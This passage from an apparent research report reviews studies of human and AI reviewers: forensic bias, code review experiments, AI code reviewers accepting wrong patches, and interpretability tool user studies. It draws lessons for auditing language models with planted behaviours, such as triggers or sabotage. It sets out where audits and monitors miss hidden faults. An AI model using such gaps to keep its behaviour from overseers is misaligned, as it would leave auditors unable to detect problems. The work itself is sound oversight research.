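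The paper's explanation is "solution fixation", where people who know a solution stop noticing the choices built into it. Whoever wrote the solution probably had a good reason for dropping the samples and did not think to mention it. The explanation is plausible for the writer but less convincing for the reviewers, who may have noticed the omission and thought it acceptable. Nobody tested the explanation by giving the question to experts who had not seen the solution.

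In a clearer case from another benchmark in the same paper, a question required the AI agent to use one file of heart recordings, but the official solution read a different file. Nine subject experts had helped validate the benchmark, but the error wasn't discovered during that process. The benchmark's creators confirmed it after the AI audit.

The agreement of the five models is also weaker evidence than five independent opinions would be, because all five received the same instructions. These included a list of 14 kinds of defect and a rule to blame the question when they could equally blame the solution, which would lead any of them towards an undocumented step. All five also missed an ambiguous definition of "frequency ratio" that the human experts had caught.

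### Withholding facts and fixing their order

The simplest remedy is to tell investigators only what they need to know. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) reports that some crime laboratories now do this, so a fingerprint examiner may see only the prints and no other information about the case.

When investigators eventually need some of the information, laboratories can reveal it in a fixed order, a method called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner first writes down the features of the print from the crime scene. The examiner sees the suspect's print only afterwards, and any change to the original description is recorded. This prevents circular reasoning, in which the suspect's print influences what the examiner sees in the blurred print from the crime scene. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) connects such reasoning with the Mayfield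 error. An expanded version of the method, for other kinds of decision, presents the most relevant and objective information first and leaves out irrelevant facts.

*Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) tested the ordering step in a preregistered trial with 308 people. Participants read about an invented man who had gone to prison for rape, and used a standard scale to score his risk of reoffending. Most had no experience of such work. The scale needed only his age and criminal history, and put him below average risk. Some participants also read facts that the scale did not use, such as his lack of empathy for the victim. All participants then said whether their own judgement of his risk matched the score.

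| What participants read | Number of people | Judgement differed from the score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the facts the scale needed | 106 | 48% |
| All the facts before scoring | 99 | 76% |
| The extra facts after scoring | 103 | 72% |

Nearly all the departures were upward. Withholding the extra facts helped a lot, but delaying them hardly helped. The data were about 7.5 times as likely if delay had no benefit as if it had one. This ratio fell to 2.75 when Oberlader and Verschuere excluded people who had used the scale wrongly, so the evidence against a benefit is moderate.

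Even with the extra facts withheld, nearly half the participants departed from the score. Many explained that sex offenders in general are likely to reoffend. Controlling the information participants receive in a laboratory does not remove the beliefs they already hold.

Kukucka and Quigley-McBride criticized the trial. Kukucka had helped develop the expanded method and also co-authored the facial recognition experiment. The critics objected that the method calls for excluding irrelevant facts, not delaying them. In their reply, *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025), Oberlader and Verschuere defended the delay by arguing that psychologists who assess offenders get little guidance on which facts to consider and probably often use irrelevant ones.

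A more damaging criticism is that the researchers told everyone the correct score after the scoring step. If reading the extra facts first had distorted the scoring, this feedback would have corrected the error before the final judgement, so the trial could not have detected the benefit of a better order.

The published numbers suggest there may have been such a benefit. Of the 209 people who used the scale before seeing the extra facts, 79% used it correctly, compared with 68% of the 99 who had seen everything. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. It could still have another explanation, since the second group had more text to read and the trial was not designed to make this comparison.

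Sequential unmasking may therefore protect the first judgement but not the last, though it at least leaves a record of how the judgement changed. An auditor could rate a set of transcripts before learning what colleagues suspect, and then rate them again. If the ratings jump, readers of the report will know that the suspicion contributed to the verdict.

### Listing rival hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst makes a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, and marks in each cell whether the two are consistent. The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it. This should counter the habit that Wason's students showed, because the analyst has to ask what each explanation rules out.

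Trials of the analysis of competing hypotheses have been disappointing. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just trained in the method with untrained analysts from the same cohort. Both groups judged how probable several hypotheses were. Those who used the method gave less coherent and marginally less accurate probabilities. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined how the 50 analysts in this experiment had used the information. Those using the method were less likely to consider base rates (how common each possibility was to begin with). In a separate 2019 experiment, Whitesmith found that the method reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people read the evidence.

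Each row in the table counts as a separate piece of evidence, which is likely a weakness because it can make the evidence look stronger than it is. For example, ten flattering replies to ten versions of one question would fill ten rows, although they may all reflect a single quirk in how the model reads that question.

These trials do not show whether auditors should write down rival explanations. Mandel's analysts were given the hypotheses with the task, whereas model auditors have to think of them, which the AuditBench agents often failed to do. A written list might remind an auditor to run a test that could distinguish two explanations, but nobody has shown that it does, and the evidence gives no reason to require the full table.

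### When background information is real evidence

Some researchers object that removing context makes investigators less accurate, because context is often true. In an experiment by Curley and colleagues, for example, participants watched short videos of a person in a corridor and then judged whether a photograph showed the same person. When it did, participants were more accurate, more confident and faster if a statement had told them so beforehand.

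Thompson answers that information is relevant to an examiner's task if it changes how likely the observed evidence would be under one of the explanations. A curved surface can distort a fingerprint, so an examiner should know about it. A confession makes guilt more likely, but it does not change how similar the two prints would be if the suspect had left the print, or if someone else had. Using the confession may make the examiner right more often but the report less useful to the court, which already knows about the confession and may count it twice.

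Counting the same evidence twice can make a manager far too confident, even if neither the manager nor the auditor makes an obvious mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain problem. The auditor receives a tip that is four times as likely if the problem exists as if it doesn't, and finds transcripts that are five times as likely if it exists. If the tip and the transcripts are independent, the odds rise from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of 69%. If the auditor's report already takes the tip into account and the manager then adds the tip again, the odds become 80:9, a probability of 90%.

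Thompson also modelled what happens when examiners demand less evidence for a match. In his simplified court, a verdict depends on one eyewitness and one fingerprint examiner. Lowering the examiner's thresholds by one unit on his scale raised the conviction rate from 62% to 74% for guilty suspects and from 1.6% to 6.3% for innocent ones. He scored each correct verdict as +1, each wrongful acquittal as −1 and each wrongful conviction as −10. The lower thresholds cut the score per 100 verdicts from 77 to 33 when 10% of suspects were guilty, but raised it from 31 to 47 when 90% were guilty.

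The objection is partly right, because an examiner who knew that nearly all suspects were guilty could improve the overall results by demanding less evidence. Thompson replies that examiners rarely know this, since they depend on what the police choose to tell them, and that weighing the whole case is the court's job.

Withholding context also has a drawback, as Sunde pointed out, because people who have to search need some idea of where to start. A model auditor can reasonably use a tip to decide which topic to test first, but the tip is a poor reason to call a borderline transcript a violation. A developer can separate the two uses by giving the tip to the person who questions the model and withholding it from a second person who rates the replies.

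## Code reviewers given the same code

Software teams usually have another developer read a change before it goes into the product. Researchers can study this code review by planting flaws in a program and giving copies to many reviewers. As in an audit of a model with a planted behaviour, the organisers know the right answer, and each reviewer decides where to look, what seems suspicious and what to report. Reading a short program takes far less time than auditing a model, so several of these experiments had more than 100 participants.

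Code reviewers, unlike most model auditors, start with all the evidence, so they are most like an auditor who reads a fixed set of transcripts.

### Thirty reviewers and seven vulnerabilities

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to search a small web application for security flaws by hand. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, and none of the developers found all seven. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a dissertation that covers the same experiment, calls the developers' overall effectiveness low and reports significant variation among them. Each developer had only one attempt, so some of that variation was luck.

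Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. They may have needed less evidence before reporting a suspicion, like the fingerprint examiners with lower thresholds, or they may have examined more of the code. A manager who ranked the 30 reviewers only by how many real vulnerabilities they reported would have favoured people who also raised more false alarms.

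Neither experience nor education correlated with how well reviewers did. A sample of 30 people is enough to rule out a very strong link but not a moderate one. If the true correlation were 0.3, an experiment of this size would miss it nearly two times in three.

A larger experiment gives some evidence on whether reviewers who find one flaw are more likely to find others. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, gave 106 developers a change to five Java files, with unrelated defects in two of them. In one file, a discount rule left out customers at membership level 2. In the other, a missing "break" command made the program overcharge for shipping to the UK. The first defect was found by 52 developers and the second by 50. If finding one was unrelated to finding the other, about 25 developers would have found both, and 26 did.

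Knowing whether a reviewer found one defect was thus almost no help in predicting whether they found the other. If some of the 106 had been much better reviewers overall, more of them would have found both defects and more would have found neither. Two defects are too few to measure general skill well, and skill may have mattered more in the 2013 experiment, where knowledge of web security would help with all seven vulnerabilities. Still, the result suggests that one impressive find is a poor reason to choose an auditor.

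### Reviewers who were told what to look for

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. Each copy had one of two vulnerabilities. Some copies were open to SQL injection. The others let an employee buy a negative number of extra days off, and the program would pay the employee instead of charging them.

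After the first review, the researchers warned participants that the code had a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| | SQL injection | Negative number of days |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

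Both flaws occur because the program fails to check what a user has entered. Many developers have seen SQL injection before, but the other flaw has no famous example, so reviewers had to work out for themselves how somebody could exploit it. An auditor may likewise find a model's flattery, which is well known in the field, much more easily than an equally simple habit that nobody has named.

The warning came with a second look at the code, so the 20 late finds could be partly due to the extra time. But 76 people found an ordinary bug in the same program in the first review, and nobody found it in the second. Extra time alone therefore seems a poor explanation. The warning may also have drawn attention away from ordinary bugs, and some people had mistaken the bug for the vulnerability.

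A second experiment tested the effect of instructions separately from the effect of a second look at the code. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 150 people to receive one of four sets of instructions before reviewing the code once. The code had two vulnerabilities. It could write sensitive account details to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break.

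| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logging flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review as usual | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Reviewers who were told to look for security problems were much more likely to find the logging flaw, but less likely to agree about it. Nearly everyone without the instruction missed the flaw, so two reviewers had a 94% chance of agreeing. The instruction lowered that chance to about 50%.

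Developers' own accounts suggest why the instruction matters. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, asked 182 developers what they look for in a review, and only 9 mentioned security. After security came up in the survey, 111 said they always consider it. Some were probably giving the answer they thought they should. Others may believe they check for security but rarely think of it unless someone brings it up.

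When a brief asks auditors to report anything unwanted, what each auditor looks for depends on their habits. Naming a target, such as sabotage, would probably help them find that problem, but the experiments do not measure what else they would miss. A manager with several auditors could give at least one the open brief and each of the others a different target.

Years of professional experience did not predict who found the flaws in either experiment or in the one with the two Java defects. Reviewers who said they actively think about vulnerabilities when writing their own code did better on some of the flaws. Asking prospective auditors about this habit would be more useful than asking how long they have been in the job. But participants in *Less is More* answered the question after learning what the vulnerabilities were, and those who had just found one may have rated their habits more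 generously.

### What a checklist added

In *Less is More*, more than half of the reviewers with a checklist missed the logging flaw, even though both checklists included items that pointed to the two vulnerabilities. About the same share missed it among reviewers who had only the instruction. The shorter checklist contained only items relevant to the code, and the software warned reviewers about items they had left unanswered.

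A reviewer who follows a checklist item on whether error messages reveal sensitive information still has to work out what each message contains. This resembles the tool-to-agent gap, because many reviewers had the right checklist item but could not use it to find the problem.

The groups were too small to rule out a useful benefit from the checklists. Combining the two checklist groups and comparing them with the group that had only the instruction leaves an uncertainty of nearly 20 percentage points in either direction on each flaw.

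Earlier results were mixed. Braz and colleagues describe one study in which students with a checklist found more issues and raised half as many false alarms, and another, also with students, that found no significant difference. Two experiments on written software requirements also showed no significant difference in the number of defects found.

A checklist may still be useful as a record, even if it doesn't help the auditor find anything. If auditors have to mark which topics they tested, a reader can tell whether an auditor who reported no sabotage had looked for it. This works only if auditors don't tick boxes just to finish the form.

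### More hours, or the same hours in another order

More time should help a reviewer, but comparing slow reviewers with fast ones is a weak test of this because people choose how long to spend, and a slow reviewer may be careful, confused or distracted. Fregnan and colleagues found no significant relation between how long a review took and finding either of their defects. In *Less is More*, people who took longer were more likely to find the logging flaw but not significantly more likely to find the use of MD5.

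The difference between the last two flaws makes sense, because a reviewer who knows that MD5 is unsafe can recognise the problem at a glance, and another ten minutes will do little to make up for not knowing it. Most of the security-instructed reviewers who explained why they had missed the MD5 flaw blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. The logging flaw takes more reasoning, because the reviewer has to trace what goes into the message. More time for an audit likewise helps more with unfinished reasoning than with missing knowledge.

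The order in which reviewers read files can affect whether they find a defect, even if the total time stays the same. Fregnan and colleagues used two files with defects and randomly chose which came first and which came last. When the file with the discount defect came first, 34 of 56 reviewers (61%) found the defect, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1.

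For the missing "break", the figures were 52% in the first file and 43% in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the uncertainty is wide enough that the true effect could be as large as for the discount defect, so these results don't show that order matters for one kind of flaw and not the other.

About three quarters of the participants said a defect's position had not influenced whether they found it. Auditors may also be unaware of why they missed something, so a log of how they spent their time is better evidence than their own explanations.

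The table gives the chance that at least one of two people would find each defect if they reviewed the same five files independently, with the success rates from this experiment.

| How the two reviewers read the files | Discount defect | Missing "break" |
|---|---|---|
| Both see the discount file first | 85% | 67% |
| Both see the discount file last | 59% | 77% |
| One in each order | 75% | 73% |

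Reversing the order for the second reviewer barely raises the average chance of finding a defect, but it prevents either defect from having the worst odds. This matters if nobody knows in advance where the serious problem is. Two auditors with the same list of topics could start from opposite ends without extra work.

In real projects, the association between file order and missed bugs is small. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 sets of proposed changes from 182 projects. Later bug fixes involved 56.7% of the files listed first and 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. Most review tools list files alphabetically, so early and late files may be different kinds of files, and a file that needed a later fix did not necessarily contain a bug that a reviewer could have seen. The result is consistent with tired or hurried reviewers, but it doesn't establish that order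 caused the difference.

Rahman and colleagues also found that each additional file in a change reduced the odds of any given file receiving a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten more files would reduce the odds by about 60%. Yet files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. Reviewers may comment most on files that were already the most troublesome, so the number of comments is a poor measure of a file's safety.

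A tool can also set the order in which a reviewer reads code. In *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review*, Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024) studied programs that scan code for known patterns of error. They calculated that reading the flagged functions first would reduce by a modest 13% the amount of harmless code a reviewer reads before reaching the first vulnerable function. At least 76% of the warnings in vulnerable functions were unrelated to the actual vulnerability. The tools also missed 22% of the vulnerable changes, so a reviewer who read only the flagged functions would never see some of the problems.

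### Diminishing returns from an AI reviewer's effort

Researchers can vary an AI reviewer's effort themselves instead of letting the reviewer choose it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on the same 90 patches at low, medium and high effort. The effort setting controls how much a model thinks, writes and uses its tools before it answers. The patches were proposed fixes that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All of them had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong.

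Claude Opus 5.5, the largest of the three models, accepted 37 of the 55 wrong patches at low effort, 26 at medium and 25 at high, so nearly all of its improvement came from the first increase in effort. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, accepted 78% at low effort and 51% at high. The experiment did not establish that medium effort was about as good as high for Haiku or for the middle model, Sonnet 5.5, so the point at which extra effort stops helping may depend on the reviewer.

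Even at high effort, Opus accepted 45% of the wrong patches, and the other two models did no better. Shen and colleagues found signs that Opus sometimes remembered the official fix from its training and that this was associated with accepting wrong patches. A reviewer who relies on such a memory may, at any level of effort, check whether a patch looks familiar instead of whether it works.

The answer key is also open to dispute. After collecting the data, the team rechecked every label and changed 11 of the 90. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required what the failed test checked. Without those 32, the experiment no longer showed that higher effort helped any model, though with only 23 wrong patches left, a real benefit would have been hard to detect.

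### Starting from somebody else's comments

Reviewers often read a program after someone else has commented on it. In 2020, Spadini and colleagues tested whether an existing comment leads reviewers to look for similar bugs and overlook others, by showing some reviewers a comment that identified a bug. According to Fregnan and colleagues' summary, the comment reminded reviewers of bugs that developers don't usually look for and did not make them overlook other types of defect.

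A full review from an AI model has a different effect. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs with injected issues, from poor documentation to serious errors. They did a third of the reviews from scratch and another third starting from a review by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4. For the rest, they started from a complete review that listed every injected issue. The researchers had written this review themselves but presented it as automatic.

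| | No review supplied | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average issues in the supplied review | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that reviewers kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Average issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues that reviewers added themselves | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Median share of injected issues found | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines with comments, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

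ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the injected issues on average, yet developers who started from them ended up with no more issues than those who started from nothing. If reviewers had found half of the issues themselves and then added ChatGPT's list, they would have had about 71% (1 − 0.58 × 0.50), assuming that people and ChatGPT missed issues independently. The figure would be lower if both tended to find the easy ones. But the developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews added so few issues of their own that they must have searched differently.

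Individual reviews covered about as many lines in all three conditions, but the reviews that started from ChatGPT's comments covered fewer distinct lines in total, because the reviewers concentrated on the same places (last row of the table). Someone comparing their reports would have seen closer agreement and might have taken it as a sign of quality.

ChatGPT did miss some serious errors, such as a hexadecimal conversion function that used base 8 instead of base 16. The additional issues it reported were mostly minor. Two experienced developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and these issues averaged 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the injected issues. The raters strongly disagreed about only 5% of issues, but their weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was just 0.315. People who agree that something is an issue may therefore still rate its severity differently.

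The supplied reviews, even the complete one, also did not save time, because reviewers had to read the comments and check them against the code. Reviewers were no more confident in their work either.

Later papers cite the experiment as a warning. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) uses it to caution against trusting AI reviews too much, and *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) calls starting from an AI review counterproductive. That goes a little too far, because the developers with ChatGPT's review found as many injected issues as the other developers and more minor issues, in about the same time. They did, however, lose the benefit that a second, separate search should have brought.

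Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI review only after they have submitted their own. They did not test this, but it follows from the problems they observed. The same order would suit a model audit in which a person works alongside an automated auditor.

### Better AI reviewers and easier flaws

AI reviewers have improved a great deal since GPT-4, and a better reviewer would supply a better starting list. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers accepted 1.0% of buggy programs when asked for only a verdict, and 0.8% when they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix. AI judges concluded that, in nearly every correct rejection that came with an explanation and a fix, the explanation identified the change the researchers had planted.

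Reviewers did much worse on the wrong Django patches, with every reviewer accepting at least 45% of them. Different models, instructions and programs may explain some of the difference. But the Django patches were also failed attempts to solve a real problem, and they had already passed one set of tests. A planted bug can be much less plausible, which is one more reason to suspect that tests with planted behaviours overstate how well auditors perform.

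Those low miss rates came with false alarms. The reviewers rejected 16% of correct programs when they had to explain and propose a fix, and 14% when they only had to explain. If 10 of every 100 programs are buggy, a reviewer with the 16% rate would reject all or nearly all of those 10 and about 14 correct ones, so more than half of its rejections would be mistaken. The Claude reviewers were more lenient on the Django patches, with 27 false alarms in 315 reviews of correct patches (9%).

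Both studies tested AI reviewers by themselves, so they don't show how people would use the better reviews. The closest evidence comes from the developers who received a complete list of the injected issues. They kept every issue on the list and still looked mostly at the places it identified. A stronger AI reviewer would therefore increase the number of problems found, but people might be even less likely to find the ones it missed.

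### Meetings and separate reviews

In 1976, Fagan set out a formal process for code review in which reviewers met to inspect the code together. Most organisations now use a lighter process in which reviewers comment through a tool at different times. Their reviews are still not independent, because later reviewers can usually read what earlier ones wrote.

A meeting has to do better than the same people working separately. About 49% of the reviewers in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment found the discount defect. If three such reviewers worked separately, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of them found it (1 − 0.51³). A meeting of three that found the defect 75% of the time would do much better than a single reviewer, but worse than its members would have done separately.

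Meetings can lose findings if people follow the first speaker or keep quiet about a half-formed suspicion, but they can also produce new findings if one person's clue helps explain another's. In an experiment that compares a meeting with a single reviewer, these effects can't be separated from the advantage of having more people. The fair comparison is between the meeting's findings and the combined findings of the same number of people reporting separately.

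The combined list also includes everyone's false alarms, as happened when AI auditors read the same code eight times. A meeting might be most useful after people have finished their own searches and need to decide which findings are real. Members should hand in their lists beforehand, so that the discussion can reject a finding but cannot prevent anyone from making it.

Studies of real projects disagree on how much additional reviewers help. Braz and colleagues cite several that link more reviews and reviewers with better security, and one on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, that contradicts them. Risky changes probably attract more reviewers, which could hide a real benefit. Later reviewers may also have read the earlier comments, in which case their reviews would help less than the same number of separate reviews.

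## User studies of interpretability tools

Nobody can understand an AI model by reading the billions of numbers it contains, so auditors who want to look inside rely on interpretability tools, which turn some of those numbers into pictures, charts or text. Giving every auditor the same tool could make their conclusions more alike, because they would all see the same evidence, or less alike, because each would have more material to interpret.

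Most experiments with human users were done before people audited language models, and they used image classifiers or models that make predictions from tables of data. Most also focus on a group's average performance, which reveals little about how much its members differed.

### What the tools show

An attribution map scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to the model's answer. For a photograph, the result is a heat map laid over the picture. For a table of data, the popular tool SHAP scores how much each entry, such as a person's age or education, contributed to one prediction. It can also combine scores from many predictions into charts of the whole model.

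In feature visualisation, a program generates a picture that strongly activates one part of the network, without needing a given input. The user then has to work out what that part responds to.

A sparse autoencoder gives the user a collection of features to browse. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes a tool for studying models that sort text into categories. In a model that sorts news articles by topic, a user can open one feature, see the snippets that activate it, such as sports statistics, and then type in a new sentence to see whether it also activates the feature.

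Features often come with short labels, which a language model may have written. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes Anthropic's method, in which a language model reads text that activates a feature, writes an interpretation, and uses it to predict the feature's activation on other text. Someone who reads only the label relies on a second model's interpretation, which can be wrong, as in the title's example of a coffee feature that activates on coffins.

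Activation oracles let the user ask about a model's internals in ordinary language. Fluent answers are easy to read, but this may be a drawback. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) found that people read more into explanations than the explanations contained, and were more likely to misinterpret the ones that were easy to understand.

### Reading the same charts

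Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave eleven data scientists a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each input, so the user can see each one as a curve. The other five used SHAP on a similar model.

The task contained six problems for the participants to notice. For example, the researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as poorly written software might when ages are missing. The chart of age against income therefore had a spike at 38, which four of the eleven participants questioned. Ten recognised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, but only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category under three names.

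The participants found 2.5 problems each on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4. If they had all been equally able and found each problem independently, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.0, which is roughly half the variance. Eleven participants are too few to tell whether the rest came from skill, the difference between the two tools, or how readily people voiced doubts (any mention of confusion or suspicion counted as a find).

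Some participants saw the evidence and explained it away. One looked at the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

A follow-up survey of 197 data scientists used the same models and charts. For the charts explaining a single prediction, only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores represented, and 54.6% did not understand them at all. Even so, about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not for deployment.

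Some survey participants saw false charts that showed the least important inputs as the most important. They had less confidence in the model than those who saw the true charts, but did not rate it significantly less ready for deployment.

Participants with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But the correlation between experience and confidence in the model was only −0.27, so experience accounted for about 7% of the variance in confidence.

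In a later study, *From Curiosity to Caution*, experts did no better than novices. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave SHAP to 12 experts and 11 novices and asked them ten questions about a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Novices answered 80.9% correctly (SD 16.4 points) and experts 74.2% (SD 17.3). The difference could easily be due to chance, and expertise accounted for only about 4% of the variance in scores.

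Users of the same tool at the same level still differed a lot. Because there were only ten questions, luck could explain up to about 60% of the variance within the groups. The rest suggests that some people do consistently better than others, although it could also arise if the questions were related.

The two groups also used SHAP differently. Experts skimmed the charts, checked them against their own ideas and often preferred to write their own code. Novices studied every chart and treated SHAP as the truth. Several experts blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model. Since everyone had SHAP, the study cannot show whether the tool narrowed or widened the differences between the two groups.

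In a preregistered experiment reported in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 119 practitioners into five groups to answer five questions about the income data and a model. One group had no interpretability tool, only ordinary programming tools and some hints. Two had static charts, and two had interactive tools that let them change a person's details and see how the prediction changed.

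People with static charts spent a fifth as long on the questions as those without a tool, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools took more mental effort but did not solve the problem. The researchers attribute this to people settling for an answer that seems good enough, which a chart supplies quickly. A tool could likewise lead an auditor to stop searching early, much as a first finding does.

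The group without a tool had the hardest task by design. If its less diligent members gave up, those who remained would have looked better than the other groups for that reason alone. The experiment also recorded how much people varied within each group, but it tested only for differences between the group averages. Comparing this variation across groups would show whether the charts made people's answers more alike.

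### Looking for a fault nobody has described

The income model's problems were visible in its data, which the eleven data scientists could explore. Some faults are harder to find because the model gives the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, an image classifier may predict a disease from the hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sold dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, the model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

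People rejected models trained on wrong labels, whose predictions were visibly wrong, and gave them median ratings of 1 or 2. Models that relied on the background of the picture received median ratings of 2 or 3, and those ratings were more spread out. Most people noticed that the map highlighted something unexpected, yet some still recommended the model. People agreed more when the predictions revealed the fault than when they had to judge it from the map.

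This is one of the few studies to show the spread of individual ratings, in a box plot. But all participants saw attribution maps, so the study cannot show whether they would have disagreed less without them.

A second experiment, reported in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), added a group that saw no explanations. The researchers recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, and warned some participants that the model might rely on an irrelevant cue. They tested attribution maps, a tool that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has chosen, and a tool that ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction.

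| Median rating, 1 to 5 | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Chosen concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people with any of the three tools were more hesitant about the faulty model than people with no tool, but no group rejected it. Only people who had both the warning and the concept tool rejected the faulty model. The concept tool requires the user to name a concept before testing it, so it is most useful to an auditor who already has a suspicion. The training-image tool produced the same median for sound and faulty models.

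Medians don't show how much people disagreed. The median is 3 if everyone chose 3, but it is also 3 if half chose 1 and half chose 5, so a tool could split its users completely without changing the median. The paper's appendix gives box plots for all 16 conditions, but its argument is based on the typical ratings.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. But it evaluates the explanation methods rather than people's use of them, and a person may overlook a difference that a program can measure.

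The largest experiment, reported in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), had 1,000 participants. Casper, Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to make a specific mistake whenever one of 12 triggers was present. For instance, adding a smiley emoji to almost any picture made the classifier label it a bullfrog. Participants looked at feature visualisations and similar generated pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options.

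Nine groups of 100 people each used a different tool, and a tenth group saw the output of all nine. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. No group using a single tool identified the triggers more than half the time. The tenth group did best, though its lead was not statistically significant.

Casper and colleagues report the share of correct answers for each trigger, which allows a rough estimate of how often users agree. If half the users of a tool identify a trigger and the other half spread their answers evenly over the seven wrong options, two users looking at the same pictures will choose the same answer about 29% of the time. If all the mistaken users choose the same wrong option, two users will agree 50% of the time. Each participant answered questions about all 12 triggers, so individual totals could show whether some people were consistently better at reading the pictures,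 but the paper does not report them.

Different tools worked on different triggers, and it was hard to predict which would work on which. None worked well when the trigger was a visual style applied to the whole picture, such as a wood-grain texture. Auditors who use the same tool will therefore tend to miss the same faults. Giving them different tools might make their reports less alike but help them find more faults in total.

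### Auditing a shopping assistant with AI help

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) studied audits of a language model instead of image classifiers. In the experiment, 71 students looked for failures in a conversational shopping assistant, such as dangerous advice or invented product details. Each student audited for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with AI help, and about half worked alone first.

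One AI agent suggested messages to send, a second flagged possible failures in the replies, and a third drafted the report. None of them showed the model's internals. The agents and the shopping assistant all ran on Gemini 2.5 models, which are well behind current ones.

| | Alone | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 248 | 310 |
| Messages that auditors counted as successful attacks | 11 (4%) | 51 (16%) |
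| Auditors with at least one success | 6 to 11 | 30 to 36 |
| Average number of attack strategies per auditor | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Replies rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |

The average success rate per auditor rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Park and colleagues also report that 30 auditors improved, six did worse and 35 found nothing either way. The ranges in the table follow from these counts.

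AI help made the auditors' results less alike. When they worked alone, nearly all found nothing, so two randomly chosen auditors had a 73% to 84% chance of both finding something or both finding nothing. With AI help, that chance fell to about 50%. The auditors who succeeded with help averaged 28% to 34%, while the others remained at zero. This gap is about three times the average benefit of the help.

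Much of the gap may still be due to luck. Auditors with AI help sent about 4.4 messages each. If every message had the same 16% chance of success, about 45% of auditors would have found nothing, and the actual share was between 49% and 58%. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that some auditors used the help much better than others. Longer sessions would reduce the role of luck and make lasting differences easier to see.

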